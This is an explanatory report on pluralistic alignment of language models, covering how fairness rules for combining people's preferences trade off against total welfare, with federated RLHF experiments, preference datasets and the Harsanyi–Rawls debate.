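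Positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions are always achievable, and the paper gives efficient algorithms for both. Pairwise proportionality is impossible for some populations whenever k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2. The theorem on small sets of reward models avoids this by allowing some error, averaged over pairs. Exact pairwise proportionality is always possible if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the responses can be placed on a line, such as from shortest to longest, and everyone likes a response less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. All three requirements concern only rankings, so satisfying them does not guarantee any particular level of total welfare.

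### Combining rewards across countries

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several ways of combining groups' rewards. In federated training, each group keeps its preference data, scores the model's answers locally and sends only the scores to a central server. The researchers trained a small Gemma model on 2,554 questions from international surveys, treating each country as a group. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers to a question by popularity, and a separate model predicted each country's ranking for comparison.

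A country's score depends on how many answers the model puts in the correct position, with more credit for higher positions. If a question has four possible answers and only the top one is in the right place, the score is 0.4. The fairness index measures how similar the countries' scores are:

fairness index = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

The researchers calculate the index for each question and average the results. If two countries have scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the index is 0.96, and if they have 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.74. If both scored 0.1, the index would be 1, so a model can be perfectly fair by this measure even when its scores are low for every country.

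| How the server combined the scores | Average score | Lowest country's score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that have scored poorly so far and switches to a plain average once the fairness index reaches 0.9. It produced the highest average and the most equal scores, but training on the average did slightly better for the lowest-scoring country. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's lowest score, but its table lists that number as the average. Training on the minimum did worse than training on the average by both measures, possibly because it used the lowest score for each response separately instead of finding the country with the lowest average.

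The later *APPA* method keeps the adaptive approach but switches to the plain average only at an index of 0.99. If two groups have running scores of 0.5 and 0.6, it assigns them weights of 73% and 27%. The Nash rule would weight equal small gains for these groups at 55% and 45%, so *APPA* favours the worse-off group more strongly. The table shows its average score on the ranking task, followed by the lowest group's score. The US survey groups people by characteristics such as religion, income and political affiliation.

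| Survey | Model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | *APPA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| International | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| International | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US | Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
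| US | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The largest reported gain for the worst-off group, 28%, came from Gemma on the international survey, where the lowest score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. *APPA* had the highest average in five of the six rows, but training on the minimum gave the worst-off group a slightly higher score in two.

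The fairness index for *APPA* was 0.82 to 0.89 on the international survey and 0.70 to 0.72 on the US one. In every row, the index was at least as high as under the other two rules. The lower values on the US survey suggest that a single ranking that suits all its groups is harder to find.

These figures give a rough estimate of the loss in average score. Models trained on the minimum had averages 3% to 16% below the highest in the same row. For *APPA*, the shortfall was 3% in one row and zero in the others. The shortfall from the best possible average is at least as large in each case, and could be larger if a better policy exists. Part of any shortfall may come from imperfect training rather than the fairness rule.

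That training problem can be large, as shown by a task in which models predicted the share of people choosing each answer. On the international survey, Qwen's average score was 0.730 before training and 0.726 after training on the average. Training on the minimum raised the average score to 0.810. The model trained on the average was therefore far below the highest average it could have reached, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the price of fairness.

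A model could get a perfect score on that task without maximizing total welfare. If half of a country's people choose one answer and half choose another, a model gets a perfect score by predicting an even split. If it then gave each answer half the time in conversation, and people valued only their own answer, their average utility would be 0.5.

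## Estimating the loss from human preference data

Running training experiments to measure how much total welfare a fair rule loses is expensive, and the results mix that loss with the effects of imperfect training. If researchers know how much each person likes each possible response, they can calculate the policies directly and compare their total welfare. Few datasets record preferences in this detail, and the closest ones have biases that can raise or lower the estimate.

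### From a table of ratings to a loss

The calculation has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each user and a column for each response to a prompt.
2. Choose a utility scale, including the zero that the Nash rule needs.
3. Find the policy that each rule selects from one set of ratings.
4. Compare the policies' totals on ratings that played no part in selecting them.

The ratings below are invented. Five users rate three responses from 0 to 100 on two occasions. Each cell gives the first rating, then the second.

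| User | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 90 | 0, 10 | 60, 60 |
| 2 | 100, 80 | 0, 0 | 60, 70 |
| 3 | 100, 100 | 0, 10 | 60, 50 |
| 4 | 0, 10 | 100, 90 | 50, 50 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 100, 80 | 50, 40 |

If we take the first ratings as the utilities, the utilitarian rule always picks *a* and the Nash rule always picks *c*. The max-min rule picks *c* 91% of the time and *b* 9% of the time, and random dictatorship picks *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time.

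| Rule | Total, first ratings | Loss, first ratings | Total, second ratings | Loss, second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 300 | 0% | 280 | 0% |
| Nash | 280 | 6.7% | 270 | 3.6% |
| Max-min | 272.7 | 9.1% | 262.7 | 6.2% |
| Random dictatorship | 260 | 13.3% | 244 | 12.9% |

The losses are smaller on the second ratings because response a's first total was partly luck. The comparison should still use the utilitarian policy from the first ratings, because picking the best response again from the second ratings would again select a total inflated by luck.

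People rarely rate the same response twice, so researchers usually have to split the users instead. They can select policies using ratings from a random half of the users and score them using ratings from the other half, which also tests whether the policies suit people whose ratings weren't used to select them. With many prompts, they should add up total welfare across prompts before calculating the percentage lost, so that prompts with little at stake don't dominate the result.

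### Which datasets allow it

The calculation requires many people to judge the same alternative responses to the same prompt. Four public or published datasets of human judgments nearly meet this requirement, in different ways.

| Dataset | People | Judgments of the same material | Form of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | One person per prompt | Ratings from 1 to 100 |
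| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | At least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts | Best of four responses |
| DICES, smaller set | 123 in the US | All 123 on each of 350 conversations | Safe, unsafe or unsure |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 in the US and Germany | 3.1 people per response on average | Five-point ratings of five qualities |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has the most suitable ratings but no shared prompts, because participants wrote their own. They rated answers from up to four of 21 models at a time, and the average participant rated 14 models, chosen at random. Researchers could therefore build a table of users by models, with about a third of the cells empty. A policy would then be a mixture of models instead of responses.

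Kirk and colleagues used this table to ask how well a single model could serve a population. In the US sample, the best model by this measure was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. That figure alone doesn't determine a loss, because in the other 55% of cases people may have liked the model almost as much as their favourite or not at all. The ratings could help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not calculate a Nash or max-min policy.

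Model rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings changed a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

The Community Alignment dataset is better suited to finding policies. To build it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) hired annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India and showed them four responses at a time. On the shared prompts, the fraction of annotators who chose each response directly estimates the random-dictatorship policy, which can't be estimated from pooled pairwise comparisons. A choice doesn't show how much the annotator liked the other three responses, so estimating total welfare still requires a model of people's utilities.

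The same researchers ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in those countries. Each person answered 20 of 60 prompts, giving about 5,000 choices per prompt. The options included a balanced response and responses from opposite ends of a value dimension. Preferences varied widely within every country, and people's average scores clustered near the balanced position. This clustering does not prove that balanced responses were good compromises, because someone who chose opposite extremes equally often would have the same average as someone who always chose the balanced response.

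DICES has the most judgments of each item, but it has no alternative responses to compare. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters judge the safety of a chatbot's last reply in conversations where a person had tried to provoke the chatbot. One of its sets has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 raters from the US and India. A researcher could treat each conversation as a choice between giving the reply and refusing, but the raters never judged a refusal, and someone who calls a reply unsafe may still find a refusal useless.

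Aroyo and colleagues found that the ethnic group with the highest internal agreement varied with the measure of agreement used. Safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations in the smaller set, and usually the expert called the conversation unsafe while the majority called it safe.

Men in the study by Ali and colleagues rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Each participant rated only five answers, so a table with every participant's rating of every answer would be almost empty.

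### A 26% loss under random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest to measuring the loss directly. They used data from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators with at least 20 responses each. They scored each response on 15 interpretable features, then estimated how much each annotator valued each feature. From these estimates they calculated every annotator's utility for every response, including those the annotator never saw.

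Random dictatorship lost 26.0% of the best total. Wojtowicz and colleagues made the same calculation for choices about kidney allocation and food donations, and for choices in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The margin in the table is the average gap between the majority's and minority's shares, so an 80/20 split has a margin of 0.60. The last column is a direct calculation, explained below.

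| Dataset | Average margin | Loss, zero at a coin flip | Highest possible loss, zero at the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 7.9% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 20.9% |

In the published losses, welfare is the gain over choosing between two responses at random. If zero welfare instead means always getting the response one likes less, a coin flip gives each user half of the difference in welfare between the two responses. Averaged over users, that half is at least as large as the best policy's gain over the coin flip, so the best total is at least twice as large on the new scale. The absolute loss stays the same, so the percentage loss is at most half the published one. On this scale, random dictatorship loses at most 13% on Community Alignment.

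The paper gives no result for the Nash rule, but the figures in the table also apply to a Nash rule that treats each comparison separately. This is because the Nash rule and random dictatorship choose the same policy when there are two responses and each user's utility for the worse one is set to zero. A Nash rule that adds up each user's utility over all prompts could lose less welfare, as in the earlier example with two topics.

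The losses are smaller than the average margins would suggest. If everybody cared equally and every comparison had a margin of m, random dictatorship would keep a fraction m of the largest possible gain over a coin flip, so a margin of 0.60 everywhere would mean a 40% loss. If half the comparisons had a margin of 0.9 and half had 0.3, the average would still be 0.60, but the loss would be 25%, because the lopsided comparisons contribute most of the achievable gain. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the loss from the average margin alone.

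Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested policies with welfare floors, which maximise total welfare while keeping every annotator above a set level, such as the welfare a coin flip would give. Under the utilitarian policy, some annotators did worse than with a coin flip. The floors prevented this, but raising them lowered average welfare. The paper plots this loss without giving a percentage. Most of the loss came from a few annotators whose floors were hard to satisfy, and including them lowered welfare for everyone else.

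The max-min rule maximizes the utility of the worst-off user, so it depends heavily on users who disagree with the rest. If it treated each comparison separately and measured utility as a fraction of each user's maximum, it would choose a coin flip whenever anyone disagreed. That would lose all the welfare that the welfare-maximizing choice gains over a coin flip, which is up to half of total welfare.

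### Responses that nobody was shown

A table can show conflict only over the responses it contains. In the six-against-four example, suppose the annotators see two versions of a and never see b. Every policy then has a total welfare of 6, so no rule appears to lose any welfare, although four of the ten users get nothing they want.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling often produces tables like this. They took four responses at a time from one model and checked which values the responses reflected. On average across models, 15% of the sets on the relevant prompts included a response that favoured traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they instead asked a model for four responses with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

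They then fine-tuned models towards each set of values using PRISM prompts. Models tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, beat the untuned ones only about as often as expected by chance, while those tuned on diverse responses from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time. A language model both labelled the training data and scored the results.

In Community Alignment, three of the four opening responses were generated with a prompt that asked for diverse values, and the fourth was a model's default answer. The 26% loss therefore partly reflects the deliberate differences between the responses. Ordinary samples would probably show a smaller loss, even though users would be no better served.

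Leaving out a good compromise, by contrast, makes the loss look too large. If researchers omit a response worth 0.8 to everyone from the six-against-four table, the Nash rule appears to lose 13.3% when it could have lost nothing. A useful table therefore needs both the different groups' favourite responses and serious attempts at a compromise.

### Lucky winners and random disagreement

The fewer people rate each response, the more chance inflates the highest observed total. Suppose four responses are equally good, with a true average utility of 0.5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest of the four observed averages will usually be above 0.5. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, its expected value is as follows:

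| Ratings per response | Expected highest average | Apparent loss from choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 5% |

Choosing at random actually loses nothing here, because all four responses are equally good. Scoring the policies on new ratings removes this bias, but it cannot guarantee that the first ratings identified the best response. Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting random groups of 10 to 100 people choose a model for everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose one with lower average welfare. DICES has many ratings for each conversation, so researchers could run a similar check by repeatedly drawing three to five per conversation, the usual number in annotation work, and seeing how much the results change.

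Random errors in the estimated preferences also look like disagreement between users. Suppose everybody prefers a to b, but the estimates are wrong for 20% of users. Random dictatorship then chooses b 20% of the time and loses 20% of total welfare, or 40% of the gain over a coin flip. The utilitarian rule still chooses a, because the errors partly cancel in the total. The losses that Wojtowicz and colleagues report are therefore probably too high.

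In the paper's own tests, the fitted preferences predicted 87.8% of new choices about kidneys, 74.5% in Community Alignment and 60.1% in the Moral Machine. For the Moral Machine, the predicted probabilities did worse on a standard logarithmic score than giving each option a 50% chance. The 41.8% loss for the Moral Machine is therefore weak evidence of how much people disagree.

Repeating questions can help separate errors from disagreement. In the kidney data, people changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated comparisons. If everyone had the same chance of making a mistake on each choice, that chance would be about 3.6%. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between people in that dataset.

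Removing unreliable raters is harder. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 US raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This removes careless work but could also remove a rater who sincerely considers every conversation safe. They acknowledge that separating sincere differences from noise needs more research.

Even very frequent disagreement in scores can be weak evidence that raters' preferences differ. Ali and colleagues found that raters' scores differed in 85.3% of cases. But if three people held the same view and each gave a 4 with 70% probability and a 3 or a 5 with 15% probability each, their scores would still differ 65% of the time. Two people may also agree about which of two answers is better even if one gives an answer a 4 and the other gives it a 5.

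### What group averages leave out

Researchers can reduce noise by averaging over many people in a group, but this can hide the conflict they want to measure. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women accept only a, and everyone else accepts only b. Both groups then average 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. A Nash or max-min rule applied to the two groups would always give a and appear to lose nothing. Applied to individuals, the Nash rule would give b 40% of the time and lose 13.3%.

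Ali and colleagues found low agreement within demographic groups, which makes this a practical problem. People can disagree even when their groups' averages are the same, so comparing averages can reveal disagreement but can't rule it out.

Population averages can also hide losses for a group. Kirk and colleagues compared models chosen by 100 white Americans with models chosen by 100 people from a representative US sample. The white group's choices tended to give higher average welfare across the population but lower welfare to people who were not white, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have preferred to consult white participants alone.

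Averaging over prompts creates a similar ambiguity. Just over 60% of the ratings in the smaller DICES set were "safe". Suppose that people who call a reply safe want the chatbot to give it and the others want a refusal. If raters split 60/40 on every conversation, the Nash rule would lose 13.3%. If they all agreed on every conversation, rating 60% of them safe and 40% unsafe, it would lose nothing.

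### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Human ratings are costly, so developers often use a language model to predict some people's choices, but the predictions are worse for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of human labels between people when a model supplies the rest.

They give each person i a supervision utility Uᵢ, which is one minus the average squared error in that person's labels. A human label counts as having no error. The method then chooses labels to maximise

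w₁(U₁ + ε)^ρ/ρ + … + wₙ(Uₙ + ε)^ρ/ρ

Here wᵢ is the priority given to person i, and ε is a small constant. This is the earlier α family of rules with ρ = 1 − α, so ρ = 1 maximises the weighted average and lower values give more weight to people with low utility. The experiments use ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5. With these settings, a small gain for someone with a utility of 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.9. Without ε, it would count 4.5 times as much.

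A person's true choice is unknown until the label is bought, so the method estimates a small model's error by comparing its prediction with the average prediction of three larger models. If the small model gives a response a 90% chance of being preferred and the larger models average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.57. If the larger models also average 90%, it is 0.09. The method repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated welfare gain, then updates that person's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best possible set of labels for the estimated objective.

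The tests of the method used collections of synthetic personas, with human labels for 20% of the comparisons. The table gives average supervision utility, in percent, for the African collection. The priority group is a random tenth of the personas, and its weight is doubled in the last row.

| How the labels were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
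| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| To maximise the average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| With priorities, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across the four main collections, the priorities in the last row raised the priority group's utility by 3.7 to 4.1 points and lowered the overall average by 0.1 to 0.2. They also lowered the utility of the worst-served tenth in most collections, because more labels went to the priority group and fewer to others. With equal weights, moving from ρ = 1 to ρ = −5 raised the worst-served tenth's utility by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

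These differences shrank further after training. Ding and colleagues trained models on the combined human and predicted labels, then measured how well the models predicted new choices. With the priorities in the last row, the models achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. Choosing informative labels mattered much more than choosing which welfare setting to use. In the two collections where they compared four settings, the choice changed each measure by at most 0.13 points for the personas in the training data.

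Thirteen people also ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited a given persona. The method's answers had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random labelling and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. The model trained on all the true labels came first in 38% of cases, and the method in 27%.

Supervision utility, like the scores *APPA* reports for federated training, measures how accurately a model represents people's preferences. A small drop in its average therefore does not mean that fairness reduces total welfare only slightly.

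Better labels for people whose preferences the models predict poorly would make an estimate of the loss more reliable, especially for the max-min rule, which can depend on a single person's row in the table. But the method favours comparisons where the models predict a large error, so the labels it collects are not a random sample. If those comparisons are the ones that divide people most, a researcher who used only these labels would overestimate the conflict. A random sample of comparisons, kept separate from the labels collected for training, would avoid that bias.

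## How the loss should be judged

Whether a developer should accept the loss is a moral question that even a perfect estimate of it would not settle. Suppose 70 of 100 users accept only response a, the other 30 accept only b, and each user's utility is the probability of getting the response they accept. Always giving a produces a total welfare of 70. The Nash rule gives b 30% of the time, so the majority loses 21 units of utility and the minority gains 9, which lowers the total by 12 units, or 17.1%. Three moral traditions give different answers about whether the minority's gain justifies that loss.

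### The argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi defended the utilitarian rule in two ways in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). One is a thought experiment in which a person makes moral judgements by choosing as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. A rational chooser then maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of everyone. If 70 of 100 users want a and 30 want b, the chooser has a 70% chance of wanting a. Their expected utility is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives a, and it is highest when the model always gives a.

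Harsanyi's other defence is a theorem with three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough for expected utility to represent them.
- The moral preferences of whoever is judging are equally consistent.
- If somebody prefers one option to another and nobody has the opposite preference, the judge prefers it too.

The judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with every weight above zero. Making the weights equal requires the further assumption that the judge treats everyone alike. Wojtowicz and colleagues also define total welfare with a separate weight for each person. In the 70/30 case, b would be the better response if each member of the minority counted more than 2.33 times as much as each member of the majority.

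Equal weights mean little unless the utilities share a scale. Harsanyi argues that people cannot avoid comparing utilities, and that they do it by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. His argument supports making rough comparisons, but a developer who has only annotators' choices between responses still lacks a common scale.

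### Priority for the worst-off

John Rawls started from almost the same thought experiment and reached a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975) describes Rawls's argument and attacks it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* In Rawls's version, people choose the principles for their society's institutions behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. Rawls held that they should not invent probabilities for these, so they should judge each arrangement by its worst position. This leads to the difference principle, which ranks institutions by how well the least advantaged do.

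Harsanyi replied that ignoring probabilities amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain. Someone who chose this way would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash. In the two-group case, the max-min rule splits the probability evenly because the chooser might be in the minority, even if the minority is one person in a million. A developer usually has some idea of the groups' sizes, so it needs a moral reason to ignore them.

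Assigning equal probabilities has its own difficulty, because the result depends on what the chooser counts as a possibility. With an equal chance of being any of the 100 people, the best policy is always to give a, but with an equal chance of being in either group, every policy is equally good. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists this rule among four standard ones for choosing without known probabilities. Another is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best choice. Here it leads to an even split, as the max-min rule does.

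In Harsanyi's most telling example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of an antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the dose goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off. According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted such implications because he thought that sacrificing the worst-off for a larger total treats them merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that refusing someone a shared resource does not use them as a means, and that if it did, the healthy patient would have the stronger complaint. He also conceded that his theory and Rawls's probably lead to similar decisions in most situations.

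The cancer patient has priority because of their whole condition, but the max-min rule in training counts only what users get from the model, so a wealthy, healthy user with unusual tastes can count as the worst off. Rawls also meant his principle for the institutions that shape people's lives. One chatbot among many is hardly one of these, although the argument for applying his principle would be stronger if people depended on a single model for schooling or public services.

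### What Nash's axioms support

John Nash asked what two bargainers should agree on. Bertsimas and colleagues restate the four conditions that single out the highest product of utilities:

- No other outcome would help one person without hurting the other.
- Exchanging the two people's positions exchanges their utilities.
- Changing the scale on which one person's utility is measured does not change the agreement.
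- Removing outcomes that the two did not choose does not change the agreement either.

Replacing only the last condition with a monotonicity condition leads to a different rule. Roughly, monotonicity means that if the options expand so that one person could get more whatever level the other demands, that person must not end up with less. The only solution that then meets all the conditions gives both people the same fraction of their own maximum, which is the max-min rule with rescaled utilities.

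The choice between maximizing the product of people's utilities and maximizing their sum depends on whether the rule should ignore the scale of each person's utilities. If one patient would gain thirty years from the antibiotic and the other three months, a rule that ignores scale gives each an equal chance of getting it. Someone who trusts those figures should reject the scale condition. The condition is easier to accept for a developer who has only preference comparisons, because they don't show how much each person would gain.

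The axioms do not specify whether the bargainers are the two groups, which would split the probability evenly, or all 100 users, who would split it 70/30. Nash's bargainers also each have a fallback, which is what they get without an agreement, and its utility counts as zero in the product. For chatbot users, the natural fallback is whatever they would do without the chatbot.

### Whether fairness counts diminishing returns twice

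A common argument for sharing is that an extra good answer matters less to someone who already gets many. Utilitarians reply that the utilities already include this. Suppose each user's utility is the square root of the fraction of acceptable answers they get over many prompts. Rising from 0 to 25% adds 0.5 to utility, while rising from 75% to 100% adds only 0.13. Even without a fairness rule, total welfare is then highest when the model gives b 16% of the time.

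| Policy | Probability of b | Loss, plain fractions | Loss, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0% | 0% | 8.1% |
| Highest sum of square roots | 15.5% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Nash | 30% | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| Max-min | 50% | 28.6% | 7.2% |

If returns diminish like this, the Nash rule loses very little and the max-min rule does better than always giving *a*. The utilitarian objects to the loss that remains. Diminishing returns cannot justify moving from 15.5% to 30%, because the square roots already account for them.

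Rawls objected that utilities inferred from gambles reflect only people's attitudes to risk, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi answered that they show how much people care about outcomes. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 evidently attaches at least a thousand times as much importance to gaining $1,000 as to losing $5. On this reading, the utilities already measure how much each gain matters.

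An egalitarian can accept all of that and still favour the minority. They may believe that both groups benefit equally from another good answer, but that people who get few good answers have a stronger claim to one. They are then counting each benefit once and weighting it by the strength of the claim. Harsanyi's theorem does not rule this out, because it does not show that a function that correctly predicts how someone ranks gambles also measures how well their life goes.

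The double-counting objection therefore applies to a developer who puts diminishing returns into the utilities and then cites them again to defend the Nash rule, but not to one who defends it because they believe that the worse-off have priority. It also doesn't apply when utility is the probability of an acceptable answer, because that measure contains no diminishing returns.

### A fair chance of a good answer

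Under the Nash policy, a member of the minority who asks 100 questions can expect about 30 acceptable answers, and will usually get between 21 and 39. A member who asks only one question has a 70% chance of getting an unacceptable answer.

The utilitarian rule never needs to randomise. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that welfare is linear over a convex set of achievable effects, so some policy at a corner of the set is always among the best. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that randomising can still be better. If two people want one indivisible good, giving it to the first person and tossing a coin for it produce the same total welfare, but Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives the second person a fair chance. This preference contradicts Harsanyi's assumption that moral preferences maximise expected utility, because nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer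 a gamble between two equally good prizes to both of the prizes themselves.

A critic can reply that after the toss, one person still has everything and the other nothing. Philosophers call fairness in people's prospects *ex ante* and fairness in what they end up with *ex post*. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice in reinforcement learning, where a developer can either average each person's rewards and then apply the welfare rule, or apply the rule to each outcome and then average the results. According to the paper, the first method suits policies that run many times, so that rewards accumulate, and the second suits cases where a single run matters most.

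The order doesn't affect a sum, but it can change which option the max-min rule picks. When the rule is applied to each outcome separately, it picks a bland response that gives everyone 0.05 over an even mix of a and b, as in the earlier examples. In the 70/30 case, this lowers the total from 50 to 5.

Frequent users will get results close to their prospects if the model makes a new random draw for each answer. If the developer drew only once, at launch, with a 30% chance of choosing b for every future answer, each user's prospects would be the same, but one group would permanently get nothing. Diamond's argument supports both policies equally, though most people would surely prefer a new draw for each answer.

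Asking again also helps the minority, since three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one acceptable answer. But this is little help to someone who cannot recognise a bad answer to a medical question. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest showing several good responses when preferences are legitimately contested. If having to read both responses reduced the value to every user by a tenth, each would get 0.9 and the total would be 90, more than any policy that gives only a or b can achieve.

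### Whether people accept the policy

A policy can only be expected to deliver its calculated total if people go along with it. In air traffic research, Bertsimas and colleagues report that proposals to minimise total delay were predicted to cut it by close to 10%, but that none had been put into practice by 2012. They say a main reason was that the proposals neglected fairness between airlines. The Nash plan kept at least 93% of the greatest possible saving in flight delays, so if airlines were certain to accept it, the utilitarian plan would need at least a 93% chance of acceptance to match its expected saving.

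If the minority in the 70/30 case stopped using the language model, the calculated total would not change, because always giving a was worth nothing to them. But later feedback would no longer include their preferences, and the data for the next round of training might show no disagreement.

Legitimacy also depends on who chose the rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes disagreement as irreducible, so the developer's task is to choose a principled way of combining preferences instead of searching for one true preference. The ways it lists to govern that choice include participatory and constitutional methods, which give people a say in a model's principles. Participation does not guarantee an equal outcome, because people might vote for the utilitarian rule, and a majority might reject the max-min rule if it meant giving up half of their utility.

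### Users who dislike inequality

Some users may care how others are treated, in which case fairness enters the sum itself. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study this for the division of goods. They use a standard model from behavioural economics:

person's score = own utility − d × average amount by which others are ahead − g × average amount by which others are behind

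d measures dislike of being behind, and g measures dislike of being ahead. Both averages are over everyone else. The designer then maximises the sum of these scores.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the fraction of ordinary total welfare lost grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality. Unlike the worst-case loss from guaranteeing everyone a fair share, it does not depend on the number of people, n. The gain in people's own scores can be many times the loss in ordinary total welfare. But one person's utility can fall by a factor close to n when everyone has similar tastes and maximizing ordinary total welfare would give nearly everything to whoever values it slightly more.

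The main result extends to language models by a direct calculation. If utilities are never negative, the difference between two people's utilities is at most their sum, so the total penalty for inequality is at most (d + g) times total welfare. The chosen policy therefore loses at most a fraction d + g of the maximum total welfare, however many users there are.

With these scores, the best policy changes abruptly as d + g rises. In the 70/30 case, the model should always give *a* until d + g exceeds 0.94, and then split the probability evenly. With six users against four, it should switch at 0.375. A mild dislike of inequality therefore changes the policy mainly when the groups are close in size.

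If one user wants another to do well, adding both users' scores counts the second user's welfare twice. Disliking being behind is also hard to distinguish from envy, and the decision about whether envy counts can change the policy. Suppose *d* and *g* are both 0.2 for the six users and the four. Counting both leads to an even split, but leaving out *d* as envy lowers the sum to 0.2, and the model goes back to always giving *a*.

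### Preferences that should not get a share

Spite is a worse case than envy. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research on people's willingness to make others worse off even when they lose out themselves, including games in which players can burn each other's money. A rule that counts every preference gives spiteful ones a share of influence too.

Factual disagreements need different treatment because a vote about a fact is evidence of which answer is right, and it doesn't entitle the voter to a share of the model's answers. If 10% of annotators preferred an answer that named the wrong president of South Africa, proportional representation would give that answer 10% of the time. Suppose 11 annotators each have an independent 70% chance of being right about a fact. Their majority is right 92% of the time, compared with 70% for an annotator chosen at random. A majority can share a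 misconception, so developers should check its answer against better evidence where that exists. Many questions mix facts and values. For example, judging a tax cut involves estimating its effect on employment, which is a factual question even if the answer is uncertain, and deciding how much employment matters relative to public debt, which is a value judgment.

When some users want to harm others, judging the loss requires deciding whose welfare counts. Suppose one user in 100 wants help with fraud that is worth 1 to that user and causes the victims a loss of 50. If only users count, a model that follows random dictatorship helps with the fraud 1% of the time. If the victims' losses are added, the model refuses under the utilitarian rule. It would still sometimes help under random dictatorship, which depends only on each person's top-ranked response. The Nash rule multiplies utilities,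 so it can fail when losses make some of them negative. Developers therefore need to exclude such responses before they apply any sharing rule.

That power is easy to abuse. Calling the preference for b harmful would reduce the minority's share from 30% to zero, and the calculated loss would not include this reduction. The test should be how a response affects other people, which we can't infer from how unusual a preference is.

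### Setting a floor

Once a developer has decided whose preferences count, the simplest way to limit unfairness is to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing every user a minimum level, or floor, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did. In the 70/30 case, a floor of 0.2 requires the model to give b 20% of the time, which loses 11.4% of the best total. Each additional percentage point for b loses another 0.57% of the best total. A floor of 0.3 reproduces the Nash policy and a floor of 0.5 the max-min policy, so the developer can see directly how much total welfare is lost by raising the floor.

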